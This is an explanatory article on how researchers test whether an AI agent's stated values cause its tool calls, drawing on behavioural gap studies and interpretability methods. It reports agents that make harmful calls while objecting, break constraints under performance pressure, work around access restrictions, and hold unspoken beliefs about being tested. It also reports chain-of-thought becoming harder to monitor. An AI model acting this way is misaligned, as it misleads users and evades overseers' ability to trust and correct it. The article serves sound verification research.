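# Verifying that an AI agent's stated values are causes of its actions

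## Stated values, tool calls and the inside of a language model

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task by taking actions in software, such as searching the web, editing files, running programs and sending messages, often with no human help between steps. When a user asks what it values, it will typically answer that it cares about something like honesty or the privacy of the people whose data it handles. Whether such answers are related to what the agent does next is an empirical question, though people who rely on agents tend to assume they are. The question is hard to settle because the same model can produce a statement about honesty and an honest action even if the two are largely unrelated.

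A stated value is a value that a model professes in an answer, a self-description or its written reasoning, or that its developer has written down for it. Calling it a value does not imply that the model has a mind. Researchers use "belief", "value" and "preference" as labels for measured behaviour and internal patterns, as *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) explains.

### The agent loop

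The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that controls what goes into the model and what happens to its output. The model only reads and writes text. The harness gives it a text containing the developer's instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model usually writes some reasoning first, called its chain of thought. Then it writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and what the tool should do, such as a command to run. The harness detects the format, runs the command and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes its next step, and this repeats until it gives a final answer or the harness stops it. One complete run, including its reasoning, tool calls and results, is called a rollout.

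An agent's stated values come from several sources. Some come from the developer. Anthropic's *Alignment* page gives "helpful, harmless, and honest" as the aim of the company's training for the Claude models. A business that deploys an agent can add its own. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample persona with principles such as "Pressure is a signal, not a command" and an invented memory of three occasions on which the agent had resisted cutting corners. Researchers elicit more statements with questionnaires, many of which psychologists designed for people. The agent's chain of thought also often contains reasons, a few lines before the action they are supposed to explain.

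In a hypothetical case, a user tells an agent to free space on a full disk. Early in the rollout, the agent writes that it never deletes a user's files without asking. It lists the folders and finds 40 gigabytes of old video recordings. It then writes either a message asking whether it can delete the recordings or a command that deletes them.

### Inside the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes one token at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, that at first encodes little more than the token's identity. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. The attention mechanism in each layer brings in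 information from earlier positions, and the rest of the layer processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token it could write next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The network's activations are the numbers it computes as it produces an output. They hold rich information about the computation but are opaque to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "lists of raw numbers". A value-related representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about a value, such as care for a user's data.

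A tool call consists of tokens, like any other text. Whether the agent asks the user or deletes the files therefore depends on the probabilities of a few tokens at one point in the rollout, those that begin a question or those that begin a deletion command. Through attention, these probabilities can depend on anything earlier in the context. The sentence about never deleting files can affect them because it is in the context. The internal pattern that led the model to write that sentence may also affect them independently of the words.

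### How a statement can relate to an action

Suppose the agent writes its promise and then asks. The same internal state, some representation of the user's claim on the files, may have caused both the promise and the question. If so, weakening that state should make both less likely.

Alternatively, the written promise itself may cause the agent to ask. Once the promise is in the text, asking is consistent with it, and the agent would have asked even if a programmer had typed the promise in.

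Alternatively, the promise may have had no effect on the agent's decision to ask. Perhaps the deletion tool's description requires confirmation, or training rewarded the model for asking whenever a request involved deletion. The agent would then have asked even if it had written nothing about values.

The safeguard fails under different conditions depending on whether the written promise causes it. If it does, the safeguard is missing from any rollout in which the agent doesn't write the promise. If the promise has no effect, the safeguard lasts only as long as the unrelated trigger that produces it. The promise and an internal state can also both contribute, since the state can produce a sentence that then adds to the state's effect.

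### How far statements and actions diverge

In much of the behavioural work, researchers ask a model what it values, put it in a situation where the value matters, and compare the two responses. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) did this on a large scale in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*. They took 56 values, including honesty, loyalty and social power, from a standard list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and combined 12 countries with 11 social topics to get 132 settings. For every value in every setting, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, 14,784 actions in all. In two independent tasks, each model rated its agreement with the value in that setting and chose between the two actions. The researchers averaged the results over eight wordings of each task.

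The choice contradicted the rating in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairs, depending on the model. The study's main measure, the F1 score, ran from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. These scores look much worse than the mismatch rates because F1 here measures how well the two tasks match on the rarer answer, "disagree". Random guessing would score about 0.3. Most of the models beat that by a moderate margin, but GPT-3.5-turbo fell below it. In nearly all of its mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo disagreed with a value and then picked the action that expressed it.

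The seven models are old; the newest was Claude Sonnet 4. The "action" was also a choice between two written sentences, with no tool involved. And some of the mismatches are hardly contradictions. In one case, a model endorsed loyalty in American religious life, then chose to publicly criticise fellow believers instead of backing them every time, a choice many loyal people would also make.

Later studies of this kind point in the same direction. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a value questionnaire and 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts by people seeking advice. The values the models professed in the questionnaire and those reflected in their choices correlated at only 0.32 on average. The correlation for human participants was 0.41, so people also show a weak link between professed and enacted values. Reasoning before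 answering does not reliably close the gap. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, had four models write advice with and without step-by-step reasoning beforehand. Reasoning modestly lowered the match with stated values in three models, including GPT-4o, which fell from 0.453 to 0.415 on a scale where chance was about 0.30. Gemini 3 Flash improved slightly.

Tests that give models tools come closer to measuring what they do. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) sent 30 models 108 plainly wrong workplace requests, such as hiding female applicants from a hiring system, and supplied 21 tools that are harmless in themselves. Varying the language, the kind of social pressure and the system prompt produced 194,400 trials. The model made a tool call with real content in 16,822 of them, and in 8.57% of those cases a refusal or an ethical objection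 accompanied the harmful call. For example, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that bribery is illegal. When the researchers replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of the ones that came with an objection changed something there.

The 8.57% figure is rough. A language model assigned the labels, and when one of the researchers labelled 83 cases by hand, this confirmed only two thirds of the model's labels of this type. The rate also varies widely between models. Llama 4 Scout combined objection and harm in half of its substantive calls, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no such calls. Still, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models and found at least some verbal refusals alongside forbidden tool calls in all of them.

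Kang and colleagues first asked each of three recent open-weight models how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then presented a compliance decision, then pushed back against the model's choice. Every model's stated commitment to the policy was at or near the top of the scale. Under pressure, only 2.9% to 6.2% of runs broke that commitment, though the decision was again multiple choice. When the researchers swapped the underlying model but kept the persona, the stated commitments stayed equally strong, while the rate of compliance shifted significantly for some swaps. Because every model commits itself equally strongly, a buyer cannot use these statements to predict which model will comply.

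Models are also poor at describing their ordinary working habits. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 86 everyday tasks. Models' descriptions of their typical behaviour matched their most common behaviour on about half of 23 dimensions, compared with a third expected by chance. One of those dimensions is when the agent asks the user questions, which is close to the disk example. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 345,667 published agent runs from 80 models and found an average correlation of 0.11, ignoring sign, between behavioural traits and self-reported personality. Both studies concern habits and traits, not values, and a personality questionnaire for humans may measure the wrong things in an agent.

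Pressure to reach a target widens the gap between an agent's stated values and its actions. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), agents broke constraints to meet a performance target and later correctly identified their own actions as unethical. Failures also occur outside purpose-built tests. The real cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) include Claude submitting a sensitive form on a live website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

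### What behaviour leaves open

All this does not prove that stated values are mere decoration. An agent might promise to ask before deleting files, then delete the recordings without asking in five rollouts out of a hundred. An internal regard for the user's files may have been outweighed by the need to free disk space in those five, and may still be why the agent asked in the other ninety-five. Or the model may have classed the recordings as temporary files, so that the value never came into play. Perfect consistency would not settle the question either. We would expect the agent to promise and ask in all hundred rollouts whether the promise and the asking share an internal cause, the written promise causes the asking, or the promise is mere decoration.

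Changing the text in a model's context, instead of only observing its behaviour, can partly test whether its stated values cause its actions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares behaviour in the same session as a self-report with behaviour in a separate session. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, models that had just described themselves as independent behaved very independently. The effect disappeared when the self-report was not in the context, and for three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, behaviour almost reversed. This is very clear evidence that the written self-report caused the behaviour. On tasks about risk, stereotyping and honesty, however, behaviour stayed much the same across sessions, so the written self-report cannot have been its main cause.

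Assigning values in a prompt has mixed effects on behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), a persona in the prompt changed questionnaire answers as intended but did not reliably change behaviour. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), web agents shifted their choices when the prompt described a user's values, but those choices remained highly sensitive to what the page's layout made prominent.

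Experiments on text struggle to distinguish a shared internal cause of an agent's statement and action from a statement that is only decoration, because in both cases the action need not depend on the stated words. A researcher can rule out particular explanations, for instance by deleting the confirmation rule from the tool's description and checking whether the agent still asks for confirmation. But there is always another possible trigger, and testing the internal state itself requires access to the model's activations. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) concludes that some agent decisions "cannot be understood from behavior alone", though it uses "value" to mean the expected payoff of an action, not a moral value. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, call agreement between a model's outputs "weak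 evidence of a shared internal mechanism".

Laboratories report that the chain of thought, which once seemed to show a model's reasons directly, reveals less of what newer models compute. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an Anthropic post of 3 December 2026, Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Considerations that an agent doesn't write down can directly affect what it does. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's activations suggested that it believed it was being tested, though it never wrote this. An agent might spare the video recordings because it represents the situation as a test, while writing about respect for the user's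 files. Its transcript would look the same as that of an agent that spared them out of respect for the files.

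## What it takes for a value to be a cause of an action

A researcher with access to a model's activations can change an internal state and see what happens to the next tool call. To say whether a value caused the call, the researcher also needs a definition of cause. Most interpretability work uses a counterfactual definition, which Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces back to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. In Lewis's version, event B depends causally on event A if B happens when A happens and would not have happened without A. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a closely related account called interventionism, in which explaining something means finding what one could change to make it come out differently.

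Suppose the agent clearing a full disk is about to write its tool call, and let R be its representation at that point of the user's claim on the files. R is causally involved in the call if changing R, with all else held fixed, would change the probability of the call in the direction we would expect from the value. Weakening R should make deletions the user didn't ask for more likely, and strengthening it should make them less likely. "All else" means the text so far and every part of the computation that doesn't depend on R. The parts that do depend on R must be free to change, because R would affect the call through them.

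The direction matters because almost any large disturbance to a network changes its output. If damaging R made the agent write a garbled command that the harness could not run, deletions would fall, but this would not show that the agent had become more careful with the files.

Such tests are easier to run on a language model than on a patient in a drug trial. The patient gets either the drug or the placebo, so nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. As *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out, a researcher can run a model on the same text with and without a change. Because agents usually choose their tokens partly at random, the researcher needs to run each version many times and measure how often the agent takes the action.

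### Necessity, sufficiency, specificity and degree

A representation R is necessary for asking if removing it stops the agent from asking. It is sufficient if inserting it into a run that lacks it makes the agent ask. A representation can pass one test and fail the other.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, had the model Llama 3.1 8B add two-digit numbers and searched its activations for a variable that records whether to carry a one. They found two dimensions through which they could shift the tens digit as if they were switching the carry on and off. But when they deleted those dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% when intact and about 99.1% when they deleted random pairs of dimensions. The search had joined two unrelated directions, one that happens to separate sums with a carry from sums without, and another that pushes the answer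 up or down by ten. The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature. They add that networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the small drop in accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the deleted dimensions.

If researchers add an "honesty" vector and the agent becomes more honest, they have shown only that the vector is sufficient to increase honesty. The agent's ordinary honesty may have a different cause.

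Specificity concerns what else changes when a value is changed. When a model refuses a request, the cause may be a representation of toxicity or a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a demographic group. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use this example in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* and note that a model that relies on the representation of toxicity is much more likely to behave well in new situations. In the disk agent, what looks like regard for the user's files could be general hesitancy. Strengthening that hesitancy would reduce unrequested deletions, but the agent would also start asking for permission to list a folder.

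Finally, R may account for nearly all of the agent's restraint or only a sliver of it.

### Total and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides an effect among the routes it takes. Vig and colleagues explain it with a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and an internal representation corresponds to the aspirin.

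Suppose the developer can add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to respect the user's claim on their files, and the representation R differs depending on whether the sentence is there. A researcher can record R in a run with the sentence and copy it into a run without it. This carries over the representation without adding the sentence. The percentages below are invented.

| Value in the prompt? | State of R | Unasked deletions |
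|---|---|---|
| No | As without the value | 40% |
| Yes | As with the value | 4% |
| No | As with the value | 22% |
| Yes | As without the value | 10% |

Write D(prompt, R) for the rate of unasked deletions, with 0 for "without the value" and 1 for "with the value". Then:

- Total effect = D(0, 0) − D(1, 1) = 40 − 4 = 36 points
- Indirect effect through R = D(0, 0) − D(0, 1) = 40 − 22 = 18 points
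- Direct effect = D(0, 0) − D(1, 0) = 40 − 10 = 30 points

The route through R by itself lowers deletions by 18 points, half of the total effect of 36. The direct effect is 30 points, so the two add up to 48, which is more than the total because each route can prevent some of the same deletions. For the same reason, removing R while the sentence is in the prompt raises deletions by only 6 points, from 4% to 10%. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total only in linear models, and transformers are not linear. Vig and colleagues found that the two did roughly add up in their study of gender bias, and called this surprising.

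R's share of the effect also depends on the scale used to measure it. Vig and colleagues measured bias as a ratio of probabilities. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, a total effect of about 93 on their proportional scale. Many other studies use logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and differences between logits behave like log-odds. If we convert the deletion rates into log-odds, the total effect is 2.77, the indirect effect is 0.86, and R's share drops from a half to 31%. Both figures are correct, so anyone who reports R's share has to give the scale too.

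The example is also simpler than many real cases because the value comes from a prompt, which the developer can remove. If the value comes from training, there is no matching run without it. The researcher then has to choose what to put in R's place, such as its average over unrelated text or its state in a different task, and that choice can change the result.

### Hard cases

Suppose the agent has a representation, R, of the user's claim on the files, the deletion tool's description includes a rule requiring confirmation, and either would be enough to make the agent ask. If only one is removed, the agent still asks, so both look irrelevant when tested separately. Mueller calls this overdetermination and argues that it leads interpretability researchers to miss causes systematically. Removing both at once would reveal them, but only if the researcher has thought of both. As *Understanding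 AI from the Inside* (2026) says, an analysis can capture a real causal pathway without identifying all the others. It seems reasonable to call R a cause here, provided one adds that removing it changes the action only when the rule is also absent.

Also, if one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, the first does not necessarily cause the third. In an example that Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. Survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, yet the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, a researcher might show that R changes the agent's written reasoning, and that changes to the reasoning alter the tool call, without showing that R alters the tool call. To show that, the researcher has to measure R's overall effect on the tool call.

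Some values affect what an agent does only when it has a reason to act against them. If the disk has plenty of space, the agent may ask before deleting simply because it has no reason not to, and removing R has no effect. If the disk is 99% full and a long job is about to crash, R may be the only thing that stops the agent from deleting without asking. A claim that a value causes an action therefore covers a range of situations, and the tests need to include some in which the agent has a strong reason to act against the value. Researchers can easily simulate a full disk, but situations with higher stakes are much harder to test. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue. Nobody can safely test directly what an AI does in those situations, so the evidence has to come from safe ones, together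 with an argument that it also applies to the dangerous ones.

A value can also shape training and be absent when the agent acts. A developer who cares about users' data might reward the agent so consistently for asking before deletions that it learns to ask whenever it is about to write a delete command, without representing anyone's claim to the data. The developer's value helped produce this habit, but nothing in the rollout corresponds to that value that a researcher could change, so by the interventionist definition it isn't a cause of the tool call. A habit tied to delete commands may not stop the agent from overwriting the recordings with a new file, whereas an agent that represents the user's claim has a reason to stop there too.

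The hardest case may be a representation of honesty that is unrelated to the agent's own commitment to it. A model needs the concept of honesty to follow a novel about a liar, and an agent that is deceiving a user may need to keep track of the truth. Work on how networks represent structure helps explain the difference between representing honesty and being committed to it. Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that a network cannot just add up the concepts in its input, because the sum would be the same for the sequence 2, 1, 7 as for 2, 7, 1. They propose that networks bind each item to a role. An approximation built on this idea captured more than 60% of the variance in three language models' representations of simple sentences like "the actor will see the chef".

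Zhang and McCoy did not study values, but the point plausibly extends to them. "The agent is honest with the user" and "the user is honest with the agent" contain the same concepts. A direction that researchers find by contrasting texts about honesty with texts about lying may track only the topic. To test for a commitment, researchers would have to change honesty as it applies to the agent, then check whether the agent's conduct shifts while its judgements of other people's honesty stay about the same.

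### From an intervention to a value

Suppose a researcher weakens R, the agent deletes more files without being asked, and the researcher concludes that the agent normally spares files because it respects the user's claim on them. This conclusion depends on at least five premises, and each is open to challenge.

1. The intervention changed R and nothing else that matters. Patterns in activations overlap, so a change to one often disturbs others. It can also open a pathway that is dormant in normal runs, a problem that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the absence of such side routes among the assumptions behind activation patching.

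2. The model uses R in the same way when nobody intervenes. Parasite features violate this premise. In a second experiment, Sutter and colleagues used the gender of a sentence's subject to switch the verb between singular and plural, as in "the woman next to the counter are". English has no such rule, and a model that is competent in English has no reason to follow one.

3. R represents the user's claim on the files. Geiger and colleagues adopt three criteria for representation from earlier work by Harding. R must carry information about the claim, the system must use that information for its task, and R must be capable of being wrong, for instance when the agent takes the user's recordings for temporary files. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the last criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success in a particular task. The more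 practical worry is that R tracks something that merely goes along with ownership in the test cases, such as a folder's name. An intervention that works doesn't rule this out. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related criticism by Wang and Veitch, who deny that a successful edit at some location shows that the concept is represented there.

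4. R plays the same role outside the tested tasks. Geiger and colleagues discuss a child who can tell whether two faces have the same expression. If the child then fails with arrows pointing up or down, the internal state that did the work represented sameness only within a limited domain. R might likewise protect videos in a home folder and do nothing for emails.

5. The agent acts from this value, and not from another one that makes use of R. An agent could represent the user's claim accurately and ask for permission only because training has taught it to avoid complaints. Every intervention on R would give the expected result. The same agent might delete the recordings if it were clear that the user would never notice.

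The fifth premise is probably the hardest to defend, and no experiment on R alone can establish it. Researchers would need to vary the surrounding motives, for example by changing whether the user could find out.

### When several explanations fit

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its sub-networks, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms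 and found 159 ways of locating one or the other in the network, all of which passed every intervention test. As they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000.

These are toy networks, and training them on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. The problem might therefore be less severe in a language model, which has learned a vast number of tasks. Méloux and colleagues fairly reply that this would need to be demonstrated.

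In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and look for a map between its variables and a network's activations, such that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm. It also matches an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence to untrained language models with random weights, with 100% accuracy in intervention tests. With a flexible enough map, a researcher might "find" care for users' data in a random network too. Allowing only linear maps avoids this theorem, but the later work on parasite features includes a proof that linear maps can also link unrelated directions, provided the directions separate the inputs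 and control the output cleanly enough.

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by distinguishing implementation from explanation. They accept that a contrived map gives real control over the network, and so count the network as implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense. A good explanation must also help predict what the system will do in new situations, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on unseen inputs.

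This suggests what to do about rival explanations of the disk agent. It may respect the user's claim, avoid irreversible commands, or avoid complaints. In the original task all three could fit the same interventions, but they lead to different predictions elsewhere:

| Possible action | Respects the user's claim | Avoids irreversible commands | Avoids complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently clear a cache that nobody owns | Goes ahead | Asks first | Goes ahead |
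| Move the user's recordings to a recoverable bin | Asks first | Goes ahead | Asks first |
| Permanently delete recordings the user will never miss | Asks first | Asks first | Goes ahead |

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations can coexist as long as each lets us predict and control the system. This is reasonable where the explanations agree, but a company that relies on the agent's restraint needs to know about the cases where they disagree.

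Lin and Liu want researchers to declare their assumptions. They write that "validation is not identification," meaning that a measure of how much the output changed doesn't show why the change singles out one mechanism. They audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, and five presented a measure of success as causal support without separating the two. The ten were hand-picked and had a single coder. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details, where one would be unlikely to appear. The counts are therefore weak evidence about the field as a whole, though the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on them.

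### Inner states or patterns of behaviour

So far we have treated a value as something inside the model. A respectable alternative, associated with the philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Daniel Dennett, is that having a value is a matter of how one behaves. We call a colleague honest after years of dealing with her, without knowing anything about her brain. The pattern of behaviour that counts includes what she would do in situations that have never come up. An agent that would ask before deleting in every situation, including tempting ones, has the value in the sense that most users care about. On this view, the agent can have the value even if thousands of small mechanisms produce the pattern, with no single R among them. Verification would then mean testing behaviour as widely as possible.

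Those who take values to be internal states can answer that no test covers every situation, and that knowing why a pattern holds is the best guide to where it will fail. Two agents that have behaved identically so far may differ internally, and may behave differently when circumstances change. But Geiger and colleagues tie the content of an internal state to its causal role, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) emphasises the later processes that use a representation to guide action. So even on this view, a researcher cannot identify a value by examining a state without also examining what the model does with it.

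The two views disagree more about how to interpret a negative result than about the evidence. If removing R has no effect, the agent doesn't act from that inner state in the situations tested, though it may still be reliably honest or careful for other reasons.

### Conditions for a claim of verification

Anyone who claims to have verified that a value causes an agent's actions should:

1. Name the value, the representation, the action and the range of situations in advance, and include situations in which acting on the value is costly.
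2. Show that the representation is active in unmodified rollouts when the agent chooses its action, and that it concerns the agent's own conduct.
3. Both insert and remove the representation, keeping the activations within the range they take in normal runs. If another consideration could be enough by itself, remove that as well.
4. Compare the result with random changes of the same size, and check that actions unrelated to the value stay much the same.
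5. Measure the effect on the tool call itself, and report its size on a named scale, alongside the total effect.
6. Name the main rival explanations and test the agent in new situations where they lead to different predictions.
7. List the assumptions that remain untested, and say what finding would overturn the conclusion.

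## Why finding a value inside the model does not show that it is used

Before researchers can remove or insert R, the disk agent's representation of the user's claim on the files, they have to find it among the thousands of numbers in an activation. They mostly use probes, differences of mean activations, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. All four read activations without changing the run, so on their own they can show that a model carries some information when it acts, but not that the information affects what it does.

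### How researchers find a candidate

A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled activations. To build one for the disk agent, a researcher could collect a few hundred situations in which the files belong to the user and a few hundred in which they belong to nobody. The researcher records the activation vector at one layer and token position in each situation, then fits a weight to each number in the vector. For a new activation h, the probe computes the score w·h + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A high score means h resembles the activations from situations with user-owned files. Researchers often measure a probe's success by R², the share of variation in the labels that it accounts for, or by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

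A probe can also do well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers introduced control tasks to catch this, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts. In a control task, they assign random labels to words and train the probe again. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, we can learn little about the model from its success.

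A difference of means needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, and a new activation's position along it serves as a score.

Both methods require the researcher to choose a concept and label examples of it, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. An SAE is a small network that learns to approximate each activation as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions from a large dictionary, called features, and the f's are how strongly each one is active. Only a few features are active at a time. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained nine SAEs on 200 million tokens each, mostly from conversations. A typical one had 16,384 features and allowed 64 to be active at once. The features come without names, so a person or a language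 model labels each one after looking at the texts that activate it most. A label like "guilt" is therefore an interpretation.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of short texts, then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that allowed an accurate reconstruction. The trained NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Their descriptions often contain false details, such as the title of a historical source that does not appear in the text. Broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur over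 several tokens.

SAEs and NLAs are trained to reconstruct the whole activation, not to find the part that drives behaviour, which may be small. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. It trained a module to reproduce the effect of a prompt change on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The module recovered only 20.4% of the effect on the model's output when trained to match the activations at a middle layer, but 47.8% when trained to match the output, even though it then matched the activations less well.

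### Information that a model carries without using it

A model can represent information that does not affect its next action. For example, the disk agent may represent who owns a folder because it will need this for its final report, while its decision to ask depends only on the deletion tool's description.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows such a gap in small models trained on sequences of balanced brackets. In this task, the researchers know the exact value of each variable, such as depth, the number of brackets open at a given point. Probes could decode depth even from sequences unlike those in training. But when the researchers removed the directions the probes had found, the models' behaviour hardly changed.

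A model may also use only part of a direction that a probe finds. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B with an AUROC of 0.98, even when the prompt instructs the model to answer incorrectly. Removing the probe's whole direction changed the model's answer for 18.1% of statements. To find which SAE features carry this effect, they removed the 16 closest to the direction, which changed only 6.8% of answers. Removing 16 that were both close to the direction and strongly linked to the output, by a gradient estimate, changed 12.1%. The features closest to the probe's direction were therefore mostly not the ones that most affected the model's answers.

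Removing random sets of 16 features changed only 0.7% of answers, but this is a weak control because most features are inactive on any given token, so removing a random few does almost nothing. The targeted removals mostly turned "true" into "false" and didn't make the model more honest. In one run, accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. A truth direction can have a causal effect without being a commitment to telling the truth.

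### Two directions in Qwen

Yap's March 2026 study is closer to the disk example because it measures tool calls. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, worked on 50 tasks in areas such as coding and research. It could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap prepared the tool results in advance so that changes on the web could not affect the outcome.

Yap looked for directions for five traits, including tool-use eagerness and risk calibration, which here means willingness to try new approaches, go beyond the task and tolerate uncertainty. Yap built 1,520 pairs of prompts across the five traits, with one prompt in each pair meant to bring a trait out and the other meant to suppress it. For each trait, Yap then trained a probe to tell from the SAE features which kind of prompt the model had just read. Each trait's steering vector was the sum of the feature directions,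 each multiplied by its probe weight. Yap added multiples of these vectors to the residual stream and counted the tool calls. The experiment had 1,800 rollouts across one unsteered condition and 35 steered ones.

The probes for risk calibration and tool-use eagerness used the same SAE at the same layer and did almost equally well on held-out prompts, with an R² of 0.795 for risk and 0.792 for tool use. Their steering vectors had similar lengths and were nearly at right angles. A difference in the vectors' effects is therefore unlikely to come from the layer, the quality of the probe or an overlap between the vectors.

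Without steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user, and it made 0.30 other calls per task. Adding three times the tool-use vector raised the other calls to 4.00 per task, nearly all of them web searches. The risk vector also made the agent ask less, but it did not replace the questions with other actions. In the condition Yap lists for the risk vector, the agent made no tool calls in 70% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering.

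Adding the risk vector clearly changed behaviour, since the agent asked fewer questions. Yap therefore goes too far in calling the risk direction "causally inert", although the vector had little or none of the intended effect. In Yap's comparison across traits, the share of calls that run code or write files, which is the study's measure of risk-taking, rose by 0.40 standard deviations, but this rise would not be significant after the study's correction for multiple tests. The same comparison shows a rise of 0.26 standard deviations in calls other than questions, while the main results report the risk vector's best effect on these calls as zero.

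In the tool-use result, the number of calls varied so much between tasks that the increase from 0.30 to 4.00 is only 0.39 standard deviations. The change to the activations was also 12.8 times the typical size of the residual stream, far outside anything that occurs in a normal run. All five vectors made the agent ask fewer questions at double strength. Yap attributes this to a shared disposition to act without asking, but reports no control with random vectors of the same length, which would show whether any large disturbance has the same effect.

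A direction can also seem inert because the researcher intervened too late. Yap's strongest vector, for autonomy, had no significant effect when Yap added it only while the model was writing and not while it processed the prompt.

A high R² here is also weak evidence that a direction affects the agent's actions, because the labels recorded which prompt the model had read, not what the agent did next. A probe could predict the labels by detecting that the prompt was about boldness. Even so, the study shows that two directions can be equally easy to decode and have very different effects on an agent's tool calls.

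### Whether readings help to predict behaviour

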